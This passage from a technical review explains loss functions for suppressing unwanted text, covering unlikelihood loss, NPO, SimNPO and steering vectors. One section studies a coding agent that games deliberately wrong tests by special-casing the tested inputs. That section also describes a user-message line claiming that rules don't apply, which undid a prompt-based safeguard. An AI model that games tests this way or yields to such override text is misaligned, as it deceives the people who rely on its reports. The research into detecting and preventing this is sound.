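They also found that the loss can raise the logit of a token it is supposed to lower if it penalizes several tokens at the same position, as Welleck and colleagues did with earlier words. Suppose one unwanted token has a probability of 0.90 and another 0.05. The loss pushes the first token's logit down with a force of 0.85 but pushes the second's up with a force of 0.40, because the penalty on the first token raises the logits of all the others. Training on a fixed completion avoids the problem, since it penalizes only one token per position.

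Their replacement, the contrastive token loss, compares logits directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{\text{unwanted } k} e^{z_k - z_{\text{correct}}}\Big)$$

Irrelevant logits don't appear in the contrastive loss, so it doesn't push them up or down. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the same Wikipedia text. When the model always chose the most likely next word, the share of four-token sequences that were repeats fell from 51% to 34% with unlikelihood loss on earlier words, to 14% when they also penalized the model's own repetitions, and to 0.8% with the contrastive loss. But the contrastive loss also raised perplexity on 50-token texts from 26 to 64, while either form of unlikelihood training raised it only to about 27.

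Their experiments also include a small case of collapse, even though the loss is bounded and its push fades as the penalized tokens become unlikely. When they penalized the model's own repetitions with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the text broke down into strings of unrelated words and runs such as "blind blind blind", so they had to cut the learning rate to $10^{-6}$. Their plots show that late in its continuations, the model gave the token it picked only slightly more probability than the others.

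### Suppressing confident mistakes in mathematics

In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wanted models to start reinforcement learning with a wider range of solution paths. They used the ordinary loss to train on 50,000 correct solutions to which the model gave low probability, and unlikelihood loss to train on 50,000 wrong solutions to which it gave high probability. Suppressing these wrong solutions is like suppressing a habit, which suits unlikelihood loss because it pushes strongly only against text the model already favors.

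They gave the unlikelihood term a small weight because they worried about unstable gradients. In their derivation, the push on the other tokens has the same factor, $p/(1-p)$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. But for a single unwanted token, the other tokens share only $1-p$ of the probability, so their pushes add up to $p$ and never exceed 1. Rounding is a more practical hazard, because in a common 16-bit number format a probability above about 0.998 can round to exactly 1, which makes the loss infinite.

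Mu and colleagues also trained a version without the suppression half, and found that nearly all of the improvement came from training on the unlikely correct solutions. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, 26.2% with training on the unlikely correct solutions, and 25.6% when suppression was added. On a model with 7 billion weights, the three figures were 35.7%, 38.8% and 37.0%. Suppression was supposed to help with variety more than with accuracy, but it also had little effect on the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, which rose 0.4 points on the smaller model and fell 1.5 on the larger.

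### The steering vector against reward hacking

Meek and colleagues used unlikelihood loss to learn a steering vector that keeps Qwen3.5-27B from reward hacking. The model worked as a coding agent on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests are deliberately wrong. It can pass them only by cheating, for example by writing special cases for the tested inputs.

Meek and colleagues started from 103 long transcripts of the model at work, 42 of which ended in a hack, and set aside 24 of the 42 for training. Another model, GLM-5, had marked sentences as hacking, but some of these only mentioned a hack or went on to reject it. They had GLM-5 judge the marked sentences a second time and kept the ones in which the agent commits to the hack. After they dropped examples with overlong prompts, 108 sentences from 13 transcripts remained.

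Each of the 108 sentences became a suppressed completion, with the latest user message and the agent's reasoning up to that sentence as its prompt. The model itself had written all of this text, so the sentences were probably fairly likely to begin with. If a different model had written them, many tokens might have started with low probabilities, and a loss with a push of $p$ would hardly have moved them.

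For each suppressed sentence, Meek and colleagues also trained the vector to promote six short completions in which the agent refuses to hack and commits to honest work. For example, the agent writes "I should not cheat here" and then promises to submit what it has. That makes 648 promoted pairs of prompt and completion against 108 suppressed ones. The promoted completions get the ordinary loss, $-\ln p$ summed over tokens.

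Meek and colleagues describe the basic method, from Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), as training a vector to make desired completions more likely and undesired ones less likely. They changed it by learning one vector from all the examples instead of one per example, giving every completion its own target loss, and, for a second version of the vector, capping the activations during training (described below).

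### The target loss and what it demands

The target, $\lambda$, enters through a squared hinge:

$$J(v) = \sum_{\text{suppressed}} \max(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} - \lambda)^2 + \sum_{\text{promoted}} \max(0,\ \text{NLL} - \lambda)^2$$

The hinge is zero for any completion whose loss is at or below the target $\lambda$, so that completion contributes nothing to the gradient unless its loss rises above the target again. Above the target, squaring multiplies the ordinary gradient by $2(\mathcal{L} - \lambda)$, so training concentrates on the completions furthest above it. With $\lambda = 5$, the value they used, the multiplier is 40 for a completion with a loss of 25 and 2 for one with a loss of 6.

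If there were a single target for the total and half of the sentences were easy to suppress, training could meet it by pushing those far past the point of usefulness while the hard ones stayed likely. Meek and colleagues avoided this by setting a target for each completion, because they expected incoherence to start with overtrained examples. Training can also stop on individual tokens. For instance, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses a truncated form of gradient ascent that stops lowering a token's probability once it is below that of a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

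A loss of 5 means different things for the two kinds of completion. A suppressed sentence of 20 tokens meets the target if every token has a probability of about 0.22, but also if one token stays at 0.99 and the rest are close to zero. A promoted sentence meets it when the whole sentence has a probability of at least $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. The six promoted sentences are all different, so meeting every target would give them a combined probability of at least 4% as the next thing the agent writes, which is high for six exact sentences.

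Making a single token very unlikely also changes the unlikelihood loss less than it changes the NLL. In the ten-token answer from the first section, lowering one token's probability from 0.9 to 0.0001 raised the NLL enough to make the whole answer look thoroughly suppressed. The same change lowers the unlikelihood loss only from 23.0 to 20.7, still far above a target of 5. To reach that target, training has to make most of the tokens unlikely.

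This can help because hacks come in many phrasings, and words like "hardcode" become unlikely wherever they stand in the sentence. But the loss also lowers the probability of every "the" and "for" in the sentence, and once the model no longer begins the sentence, making the sentence's last words unlikely changes little about what the agent does.

### Other limits on the vector

Besides setting a target loss, Meek and colleagues limited the training by running only 25 steps of the Adam optimizer, using all the examples at every step, clipping the gradient's length to 1, and shrinking the vector back to a length of 24 whenever it grew longer.

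The cap on length probably took effect almost at once. Adam's first step changes each number in the vector by about the learning rate, here 0.3, however small the gradient is. A vector of a few thousand numbers therefore has a length of about 20 after one step. So the cap would have prevented most of the runaway growth that gradient ascent causes, whichever loss was used.

They also rescaled the trained vector to a length of 12, 16 or 20 for the tests, so the target loss helped determine the vector's direction but not its strength. A suppressed sentence that met its target in training may therefore be above or below it at the strength the agent runs with.

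### Results on the coding tasks

Meek and colleagues tested each method on 30 tasks they had not used to build the vectors. The agent attempted each task twice, for 60 runs per method. They counted how often it hacked and how often it ended with an honest submission. To check ability, they also ran the agent on the original versions of the tasks, which have correct tests, and counted how many it solved. The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals.

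| Method | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% (18–37) | 60% (49–70) | 75% (65–83) |
| Learned vector, strength 12 | 0% (0–4) | 88% (80–94) | 77% (67–84) |
| Learned vector, strength 16 | 0% (0–4) | 92% (84–96) | 82% (72–88) |
| Learned vector, strength 20 | 0% (0–4) | 95% (88–98) | 72% (61–80) |
| Learned vector, capped at −4 | 3% (1–10) | 83% (74–90) | 70% (60–79) |
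| Learned vector, capped at −8 | 2% (0–7) | 75% (65–83) | 63% (53–73) |
| Learned vector, capped at −12 | 0% (0–4) | 75% (65–83) | 65% (54–74) |
| Averaged vector, strength 6 | 0% (0–4) | 78% (68–86) | 77% (67–84) |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% (0–7) | 78% (68–86) | 77% (67–84) |

Hacking fell from 27% to 0%, or from 16 of 60 runs to none, which is too large a drop to be chance. The rise in the solve rate from 75% to 82% could be chance. It is a difference of only four runs, the intervals for the two rates overlap from 72% to 83%, and the agent solved 77% with the vector at a lower strength and 72% at a higher one. The safest reading is that the vector did not measurably change the agent's ability. The intervals may also be slightly too narrow, since they treat the 60 runs as independent when there are only 30 tasks.

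The capped version of the vector is meant to disturb the model less. For a direction $v$ of length 1, it measures how far the activations $h$ extend along $v$ and trims only the part above a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\ v^\top h - \tau)\,v$$

Activations below the threshold don't change, so many tokens are unaffected. Meek and colleagues trained this version with the cap in place and a threshold of −8, which removed nearly all of the hacking. But the agent solved only 63% to 70% of the original tasks across the three thresholds. Each result is below the baseline, though its interval overlaps the baseline's. Adding the vector at every reasoning token, a blunter operation, worked better on these tasks.

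The prompting baseline, which needs no training, did almost as well as the learned vector. Meek and colleagues added a list of rules to the end of the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. The rules forbid special-casing the tests and ask the agent to report tests that can't be satisfied. Hacking fell to 2%. They argue that prompts are fragile, and tested this by adding a sentence to the user's message saying that the only goal was to make the tests pass and that any rule in the way didn't apply. This undid most of the improvement. They did not report results for the same sentence with the steered agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vector is less fragile.

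### How much of the effect comes from the loss

Meek and colleagues did not test a vector trained with gradient ascent in place of unlikelihood loss, or one trained on only the suppressed sentences or only the promoted completions. They therefore did not measure how much the suppression loss contributes. The vector might work as well if they had trained it only to make the honest sentences likely.

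Several of their results make that plausible. The averaged vector in the table uses no loss. It is the difference between the mean activations over sentences in which the agent hacks and over sentences in which it declines to. It also brought hacking to 0%, with a solve rate of 77%. The methods differ most clearly in honest submissions, the behavior that the learned vector's promoted completions describe. The learned vector reached 88% to 95%. The averaged vector reached at most 88%, at a strength of 4, but with a solve rate of 70% and one run in 60 still hacking.

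The learned vectors are also hard to interpret. Meek and colleagues used J-lens, a method that lists the tokens a direction in the activations most favors. For the averaged vector, the list for the hacking end includes words such as "trick" and "disguised". For the learned vectors, the lists contain digits, punctuation and unrelated words. Meek and colleagues suspect that optimization finds another way to produce the promoted text and doesn't isolate the concept of hacking.

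The mathematics experiments by Mu and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison, and their gain came from the half of the loss that promotes text. Those experiments changed the weights of much smaller models and had a different goal, so they can't settle the question for a steering vector, but they are a reason to run the comparison.

### Transfer to other kinds of reward hacking

Meek and colleagues also tried the vectors on School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly written tasks. Each prompt names the measure used for scoring, which is easy to exploit, for example by stuffing a text with keywords. They used 91 of 400 prompts to choose the strengths and tested on the other 309. The GLM-5 judge labeled each answer as a hack or not and marked answers as degenerate if they were empty, broke off or got stuck in a repetition loop.

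This second label is the best check on collapse in their experiments, because a vector can also reduce hacking by making the model unable to answer.

| Method | Hacked | Honest and complete | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42% (38–47) | 54% (50–59) | 4% (2–6) |
| Coding vector, strength 20 | 23% (19–27) | 67% (62–71) | 11% (8–14) |
| Refusal vector, strength 24 | 12% (10–16) | 82% (78–85) | 6% (4–8) |
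| Refusal vector, strength 28 | 6% (4–8) | 83% (80–87) | 11% (8–14) |
| Averaged vector, strength 24 | 28% (24–32) | 72% (67–76) | 1% (0–2) |

The vector from the coding tasks cut hacking by 19 points, but honest and complete answers rose by only 13. Degenerate answers, which nearly tripled, made up most of the difference, so part of the apparent suppression came from the model producing useless answers.

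Meek and colleagues then trained a second vector, the refusal vector. Since these tasks have nothing to submit, they replaced the promoted completions with shorter ones that only reject hacking. At a strength of 24, hacking fell to 12%, with barely more degenerate answers than without any vector. The change in the promoted text clearly mattered, but the two vectors also ran at different strengths, so this comparison isn't a clean test either.

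Raising the strength from 24 to 28 halved the remaining hacks, from 12% to 6%. Honest and complete answers rose only from 82% to 83%, while degenerate ones rose from 6% to 11%, so nearly all of the drop in hacks came from breaking the model's answers. Someone who tracked only the hack rate would have chosen the higher strength. The judge catches empty or looping answers, but it would pass a fluent answer that is worse than before.

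Steering against hacking can affect other behavior too. Meek and colleagues had the model write short stories in which the main character must answer an awkward question, such as whether a stereo broke before or during shipping. Using the averaged vector, the model wrote 20 stories for each of six prompts at each steering strength. Across the six prompts, the character lied in 33% of stories without steering, 27% with strong steering against hacking and 56% with equally strong steering toward it. But on one prompt, steering against hacking increased lying. A job candidate who had overstated her résumé lied in 70% of the unsteered stories and 90% of those steered against hacking. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the learned vector, so its side effects outside the tested tasks are unknown.

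### A vision-language vector with an anchor

*One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026) uses the same loss to try to stop a model that describes images from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. The method learns a vector from a single image with two captions, both written by the model, one accurate and one with invented objects. The accurate caption gets the ordinary loss and the inaccurate one gets unlikelihood loss. Each time the model is used, the software adds the vector to the activations at the positions that represent the image.

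To each half of the loss, Shi and colleagues add a penalty on the distance between the vector $v$ and a fixed reference, which they call the generative anchor:

$$E_{\text{GA}} = \alpha\, f(I) - \beta\, f(I')$$

Here $I$ is the real image, and $I'$ is the picture an image generator makes from the model's caption. The function $f$ turns a picture into the numbers that the language model takes as input, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. If the caption mentions a bird that isn't there, the generated picture will probably contain one, and subtracting that picture's numbers gives a direction away from the invented bird. The penalty keeps the vector near this direction, whose meaning doesn't depend on the loss, so training can't lengthen the vector freely or turn it toward whatever lowers the loss.

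Shi and colleagues set the weight on the penalty to the current loss on the captions divided by the current distance, which makes the penalty about as large as the caption loss. They presumably hold that weight fixed while computing each gradient, because otherwise the distance would cancel out and the anchor would have no effect. The pull toward the anchor weakens as the caption loss falls, so the anchor restrains the vector most in the early steps.

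On 500 images, the vector reduced the share of captions with invented objects from 53.0% to 28.8% in LLaVA-v1.5, an open vision-language model. The share of real objects that the captions mentioned fell only from 81.0% to 77.3%, so the model was not simply saying less. Using the anchor directly, without any training, reduced the share of captions with invented objects only to 47.8%, which suggests that the training helped. Shi and colleagues also credit the anchor with much better results, but they report no run that trained the vector without it, so its value is untested, like that of the suppression loss in the reward-hacking vector. The gain was far smaller on Qwen2-VL, a newer model, where an average of two hallucination rates fell from 14.9% to 13.3%.

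The effect depended on the vector's strength here as well. Shi and colleagues found that small amounts of the vector reduced the number of invented objects at every layer they tested, but large amounts in the middle layers increased it.

They also report that the vector easily overfits on yes-or-no questions, so the model ends up answering "yes" to everything or "no" to everything. The derivatives at the start of this section predict this. When only two answers are possible, all the probability that training takes from one goes to the other. Because the software adds the vector for every image, the same shift also affects questions where the suppressed answer was right.

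## Negative preference optimization on the TOFU authors

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is gradient ascent with a weight on each unwanted answer. The weight shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was before training. Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to prevent the collapse they had seen with gradient ascent. They derived the weight from direct preference optimization (DPO), the training method in which Ren and Sutherland found the squeezing effect.

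### From pairs of answers to unwanted answers alone

DPO uses prompts with two answers each, where a person has marked one answer as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an older procedure with two stages. In that procedure, developers train a reward model to score answers the way people would. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it stood before this training. For a reward $r$, the best possible result of the second stage has a known form:

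$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z(x)$, so the language model can serve as the reward model.

The usual model of human choice says that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves a loss that developers can minimize directly:

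$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The gradient combines ordinary training on the preferred answer with gradient ascent on the rejected one. Both have the same weight, which shrinks once the model ranks the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight. When they asked the resulting model to summarize forum posts, it wrote long runs of "when when when". They call this baseline unlikelihood training, but for the rejected answer it minimizes $\ln p$ rather than the unlikelihood loss, $-\ln(1-p)$.

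A forget set contains unwanted answers but no preferred ones. A developer could use "I don't know" as the preferred answer, and Zhang and colleagues tested DPO this way, but the models then tended to say "I don't know" to commonsense questions as well. NPO drops the preferred answer from the formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \ln \sigma\!\left(-\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right) = \frac{2}{\beta} \ln\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

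The reference model here is the model before unlearning, which every developer has. The gradient is the one for gradient ascent multiplied by a weight $W$:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = W\,\nabla \ln \pi(y|x), \qquad W = \frac{2\pi^{\beta}}{\pi^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start of training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $W$ is 1 and the first step is identical to a gradient ascent step. As $\pi$ falls toward zero, so does $W$. The loss can't go below zero, but it has no stopping point because $W$ never reaches zero.

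The constant $\beta$ decides how much NPO differs from gradient ascent. As $\beta$ approaches zero, both $\pi^{\beta}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}$ approach 1, and $W$ approaches 1 however unlikely the answer has become. The loss shows the same thing when expanded for small $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\ln 2 + \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\beta}{4}\left(\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2 + \dots$$

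The term $(2/\beta)\ln 2$ doesn't depend on the model, and the squared term vanishes as $\beta$ approaches 0, which leaves the gradient ascent loss plus a constant. A smaller $\beta$ also puts the lower bound further below the starting loss. The gap is $(2/\beta)\ln 2$, which is 1.4 for $\beta = 1$ and 13.9 for $\beta = 0.1$.

### How quickly the push fades

For an answer of a single token, the push on the token's logit is $W(1-p)$. In the sentence about Carmen Montenegro's genre, "Historical" starts at 0.70, and the pushes are:

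| Probability of "Historical" | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood loss | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.58 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.41 |

With $\beta = 1$, NPO behaves much like unlikelihood loss once the word is unlikely. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is closer to gradient ascent, and the push drops below 0.1 only when the probability is around one in ten trillion. Both versions formally saturate, but for $\beta = 0.1$ this guarantees very little in practice.

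At a single position, NPO's weight changes how fast the logits move but not their path, as with unlikelihood loss. NPO therefore doesn't prevent the squeezing effect, but it can slow training before the effect becomes extreme. With a learning rate of 1, gradient ascent needs 10 steps to bring the probability of "Historical" down to one in a million, while NPO needs about 14 with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 175,000 with $\beta = 1$.

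### The weight belongs to the whole answer

TOFU answers are full sentences, and $W$ uses the probability of the whole answer. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and training lowers each token's probability from 0.9 to 0.8. The answer's probability falls to about 9% of its original value. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is then 0.17, so most of the push to lower the answer's probability is gone even though every token is still likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.88. A small $\beta$ therefore makes more sense for sentences than for single tokens. This is probably why *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searched values between 0.05 and 0.2 when running NPO on TOFU.

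NPO gives every token in an answer the same weight. In the ten-token answer from the first section, lowering a single token's probability to 0.0001 cuts the weight to 0.0002 with $\beta = 1$, so NPO almost stops training on the answer while the other nine tokens are still intact.

NPO also forgets long answers faster than short ones, because more tokens contribute to the gradient. Fan and colleagues estimate that the number of steps NPO needs to bring the average token to a given probability is inversely proportional to the answer's length. They checked this on the 10-author task by splitting the 200 forgotten questions by answer length. Forget quality was 0.81 on the half with longer answers and 0.58 on the half with shorter ones.

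Comparing each answer with the reference model can also make training push harder on answers that need it less. Suppose two answers both have a probability of 0.01, but the first had 0.9 before training and the second had 0.02. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is 0.02 for the first answer and 0.67 for the second, even though the second was already unlikely before training.

Fan and colleagues tested such a case by fine-tuning a model on the remaining authors and half of the forget set, then using NPO to unlearn both halves. Forget quality was 0.47 on the half the model had never seen and 0.00 on the half it had memorized. Many real forget sets are probably mixed like this, because a developer who receives a deletion request often can't tell which documents the model memorized.

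### Why NPO drifts more slowly

Gradient ascent moves a model away from its starting point at a constant speed, but Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO's movement grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A sketch for one logit shows why. Once an answer is unlikely, $W$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-\beta s}$, where $s$ is how far the logit has fallen. The speed is then $ds/dt = c\,e^{-\beta s}$ for some constant $c$, and the solution is

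$$s = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + \beta c t)$$

Under gradient ascent, the speed stays near $c$ and $s$ is about $ct$. The formulas for NPO and gradient ascent nearly agree until $t$ is comparable to $1/(\beta c)$, so NPO behaves like gradient ascent for ten times as long with $\beta = 0.1$ as with $\beta = 1$.

The theorem itself concerns binary logistic regression, in which a model with weights $\theta$ gives label 1 the probability $\sigma(\langle x, \theta\rangle)$. It assumes that there are no more forget examples than weights, that the inputs are linearly independent with lengths between fixed limits, and that different inputs are nearly at right angles. Training uses plain gradient descent on the forget set alone, with step size $\eta$. After $t$ steps on $n$ examples, the distance from the initial model is

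$$\text{gradient ascent: between } C_1\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ and } C_2\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{NPO: about } C_3\sqrt{n}\,\ln\!\left(1 + C_4\frac{\eta t}{n}\right)$$

The constants depend on the size of the inputs and the initial weights and, for NPO, on $\beta$. The distance in the theorem is the total change in the logits of the forget examples, so a bound on it limits changes on other inputs only to the extent that they resemble the forget examples.

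The assumption that inputs are nearly perpendicular also matters, because it implies that suppressing one example barely changes the others. Adding the same steering vector to every prompt violates this assumption.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small classifier with plain gradient descent, on 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. Over 2,000 steps of unlearning, they measured how far its predictions were from those of a classifier trained only on the examples to keep. Gradient ascent and NPO, each with a retain loss, both brought the predictions on the forget set close to that classifier's within 1,200 steps. The predictions on the retain set then diverged under gradient ascent, but under NPO they slowly worsened and leveled off, even though NPO's learning rate was ten times as high.

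### How AdamW changes the picture

The language model experiments used AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. For each parameter, AdamW divides an average of recent gradients by the square root of an average of recent squared gradients. Multiplying the loss by a constant scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the update stays the same. Zhang and colleagues mention this scale invariance when they vary the weight of the retain loss, but they don't apply it to their theorem.

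If $W$ fell to 0.1 on every unwanted answer and stayed there for thousands of steps, AdamW would presumably scale the updates back up, eventually to about their size under gradient ascent, and NPO's logarithmic slowdown would disappear.

TOFU runs are too short for AdamW to scale the smaller gradients back up fully. Ten epochs on 10 authors take about 60 steps, while AdamW's default average of squared gradients reaches back about 1,000 steps and so still includes the large early gradients. If $W$ is 1 for thirty steps and 0.1 for the next thirty, the last update is about a fifth as large as under gradient ascent. With plain gradient descent in place of AdamW, it would be about a tenth as large.

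AdamW can't undo the other benefit of a shrinking weight, which is that a retain loss then supplies more of the combined gradient.

The drift that Zhang and colleagues measured fits this account. On the forget set, the KL divergence between the unlearned and original models exploded under gradient ascent, while under NPO it grew much more slowly and settled at a moderate level after several epochs. The declining learning rate flattens any curve, but both methods used the same schedule.

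### Results on the invented authors

When the task was to forget 2 authors, NPO came close to perfect forget quality with competitive model utility, whether used alone or with a retain loss or a KL penalty on the retain set. Some other methods also passed a forget quality of 0.05. With 10 authors, only the NPO methods passed 0.05. With 20 authors, only NPO with a retain loss kept a meaningful forget quality while preserving most of the model's utility. The scores come from the best epoch of each run, but the choice of epoch matters less for NPO than for gradient ascent, because NPO's forget quality leveled off after several epochs.

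The retain loss helped more than Zhang and colleagues expected. When they raised its weight from 0 to 5 on the 20-author task, utility rose throughout, as expected, but forget quality also rose until the weight reached 2, then fell. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts, so the resulting model resembles one that never learned about those authors.

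The paper also introduced larger tasks. With 40 and 60 authors to forget, NPO with a retain loss was again the only method with forget quality above 0.05. With 100 authors, half of the data, its forget quality was only about 0.001. Raising the weight on the retain loss to 5 brought forget quality above 0.05, with utility above 0.55. A weight of 12 did the same with 180 of the 200 authors to forget.

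These last results are weaker than they look. The test needs paraphrased and false answers, which TOFU provides only for its standard questions, so the researchers scored every larger task on the questions about the original 20 authors. They also tuned the weights for these particular tasks, which a developer without a retrained model for comparison couldn't do in the same way.

Model utility also doesn't fully reflect the damage. In Fan and colleagues' run with 10 authors to forget, NPO with a retain loss reduced utility only from 0.62 to 0.57. But ROUGE-L recall on questions about the remaining invented authors fell from 0.98 to 0.47, and the probability of the correct answers fell from 0.99 to 0.51. Recall on real authors and world facts stayed within two points of its original value.

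Utility hardly changed because it is a harmonic mean, which depends most on its lowest components. Those were the probabilities for real authors and world facts, which were both around 0.44 before training and happened to rise. The model got worse on the remaining invented authors, as expected when training changes its weights.

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, found far more damage on the 10-author task, where utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11 under NPO. They suspected the ordinary words in the answers were responsible, so they had GPT-4 mark the words that carry the unwanted information and applied NPO only to those. Utility still fell by 74%, and the NLL of the unmarked words rose even though the loss no longer included them. Adding the ordinary loss on the unmarked words slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

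Zhou and colleagues trace the remaining damage to softmax, since training can lower a token's probability by raising the logits of other tokens. They replaced the ratio of probabilities with a difference in logits:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_{\text{ref}} - z)\big)$$

where $z$ is the unwanted token's logit, averaged over the marked tokens, and $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the same average in the model before unlearning. In the four-token example, this loss pushes down the logit for "Historical" and leaves the other three alone, which is the ideal result. Together with the ordinary loss on unmarked words, it kept most of the model's utility and reached a forget quality comparable to NPO's. The formula has a loophole, however. A network could lower all of its logits by the same amount, which reduces the loss without changing a single probability.

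### Short runs in which the weight made no difference

In *H2DF*, Yao (2026) found that NPO and gradient ascent gave almost identical results with small LoRA adapters and AdamW. On the 10-author TOFU task, the average NLL per token on the forget set rose from 1.004 to 1.560 after gradient ascent and 1.561 after NPO. On the retain set, it was 1.280 after gradient ascent and 1.282 after NPO. The two methods also gave nearly identical results on a task that involved forgetting news articles. Each comparison used one random seed, but a coincidence on both tasks is unlikely.

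The match makes sense if the runs ended before the weight $W$ had much effect. Fan and colleagues found that most values of $W$ were close to 1 in the first epoch of their NPO runs, and that NPO reduced utility most in the early epochs. In Yao's TOFU run, an increase of 0.56 in the NLL per token would leave $W$ at 0.97 if the ratio used token averages and $\beta$ were 0.1. If the ratio used whole answers of 30 tokens instead, $W$ would have fallen to about 0.3, and AdamW would have had to offset most of that reduction for the results to match.

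Zhang and colleagues measured NPO's advantage when training went on long enough for gradient ascent to ruin the model. A developer who stops early shouldn't expect much benefit from NPO.

### SimNPO, a version without the reference model

Fan and colleagues wanted to remove the reference model, since it makes NPO favor answers that the model hardly knew. Deleting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the formula for $W$ doesn't work, because the remaining weight is constant and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Instead, they replaced the ratio with the answer's average token probability, $\bar p = \pi^{1/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and the average is a geometric mean. They call the result SimNPO:

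$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\sigma(-\beta\ln\bar p - \gamma), \qquad W' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1 + \bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

The weight $W'$ is for $\gamma = 0$, their default. Larger values of $\gamma$ demand more suppression and lowered utility in their tests.

SimNPO's weight depends on how likely the answer is now, regardless of how likely it was before unlearning. With $\beta = 2.5$, which is within the range searched in the SimNPO paper, the fraction in $W'$ is 0.99 for an answer whose tokens have an average probability of 0.99, and 0.30 for one whose tokens average 0.5. Answers that the model barely knows therefore get a small push from the first step. Dividing by $|y|$ stops long answers from dominating. When the test was repeated with the half-memorized forget set, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.70 on both halves, and its utility was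 0.57, compared with 0.49 for NPO.

The table gives their results for the standard tasks with Llama-2-7B-chat. The results for 10 authors are averages over five runs. NPO and SimNPO include a retain loss here, as GradDiff does.

| Method | Forget quality, 10 authors | Utility, 10 authors | ROUGE-L, remaining authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Utility, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
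| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 0.42 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The ROUGE-L column is for the 10-author task. SimNPO is better than NPO in every column, but the two differ much less from each other than either does from gradient ascent. NPO's answers to the forgotten questions sometimes repeated themselves or contained stray German words such as "Hinweis". SimNPO mostly avoided this, though on one question about an author's style both models wrote "running" over and over.

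*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports worse results for SimNPO, with utility far below the original model's even with a retain loss. It attributes this to the missing reference model, since nothing in the loss limits how far the model drifts. But NPO's loss doesn't limit drift either. Its reference model enters the loss only through the probabilities of the unwanted answers and never pulls the model back. In both methods, any protection for other prompts has to come from the retain loss or from the push against unwanted answers weakening as they become less likely.

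### Forgetting biology, and false "I don't know" answers

What a model learned in its original training is harder to separate from the rest of its knowledge than facts about TOFU's authors are. WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, tests unlearning of this kind, and its forget set for biosecurity consists of plain biology texts. When Fan and colleagues used NPO to unlearn these texts from Zephyr-7B-beta, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But MMLU accuracy also fell, from 59% to 44%, and SimNPO did only a little better, at 48%.

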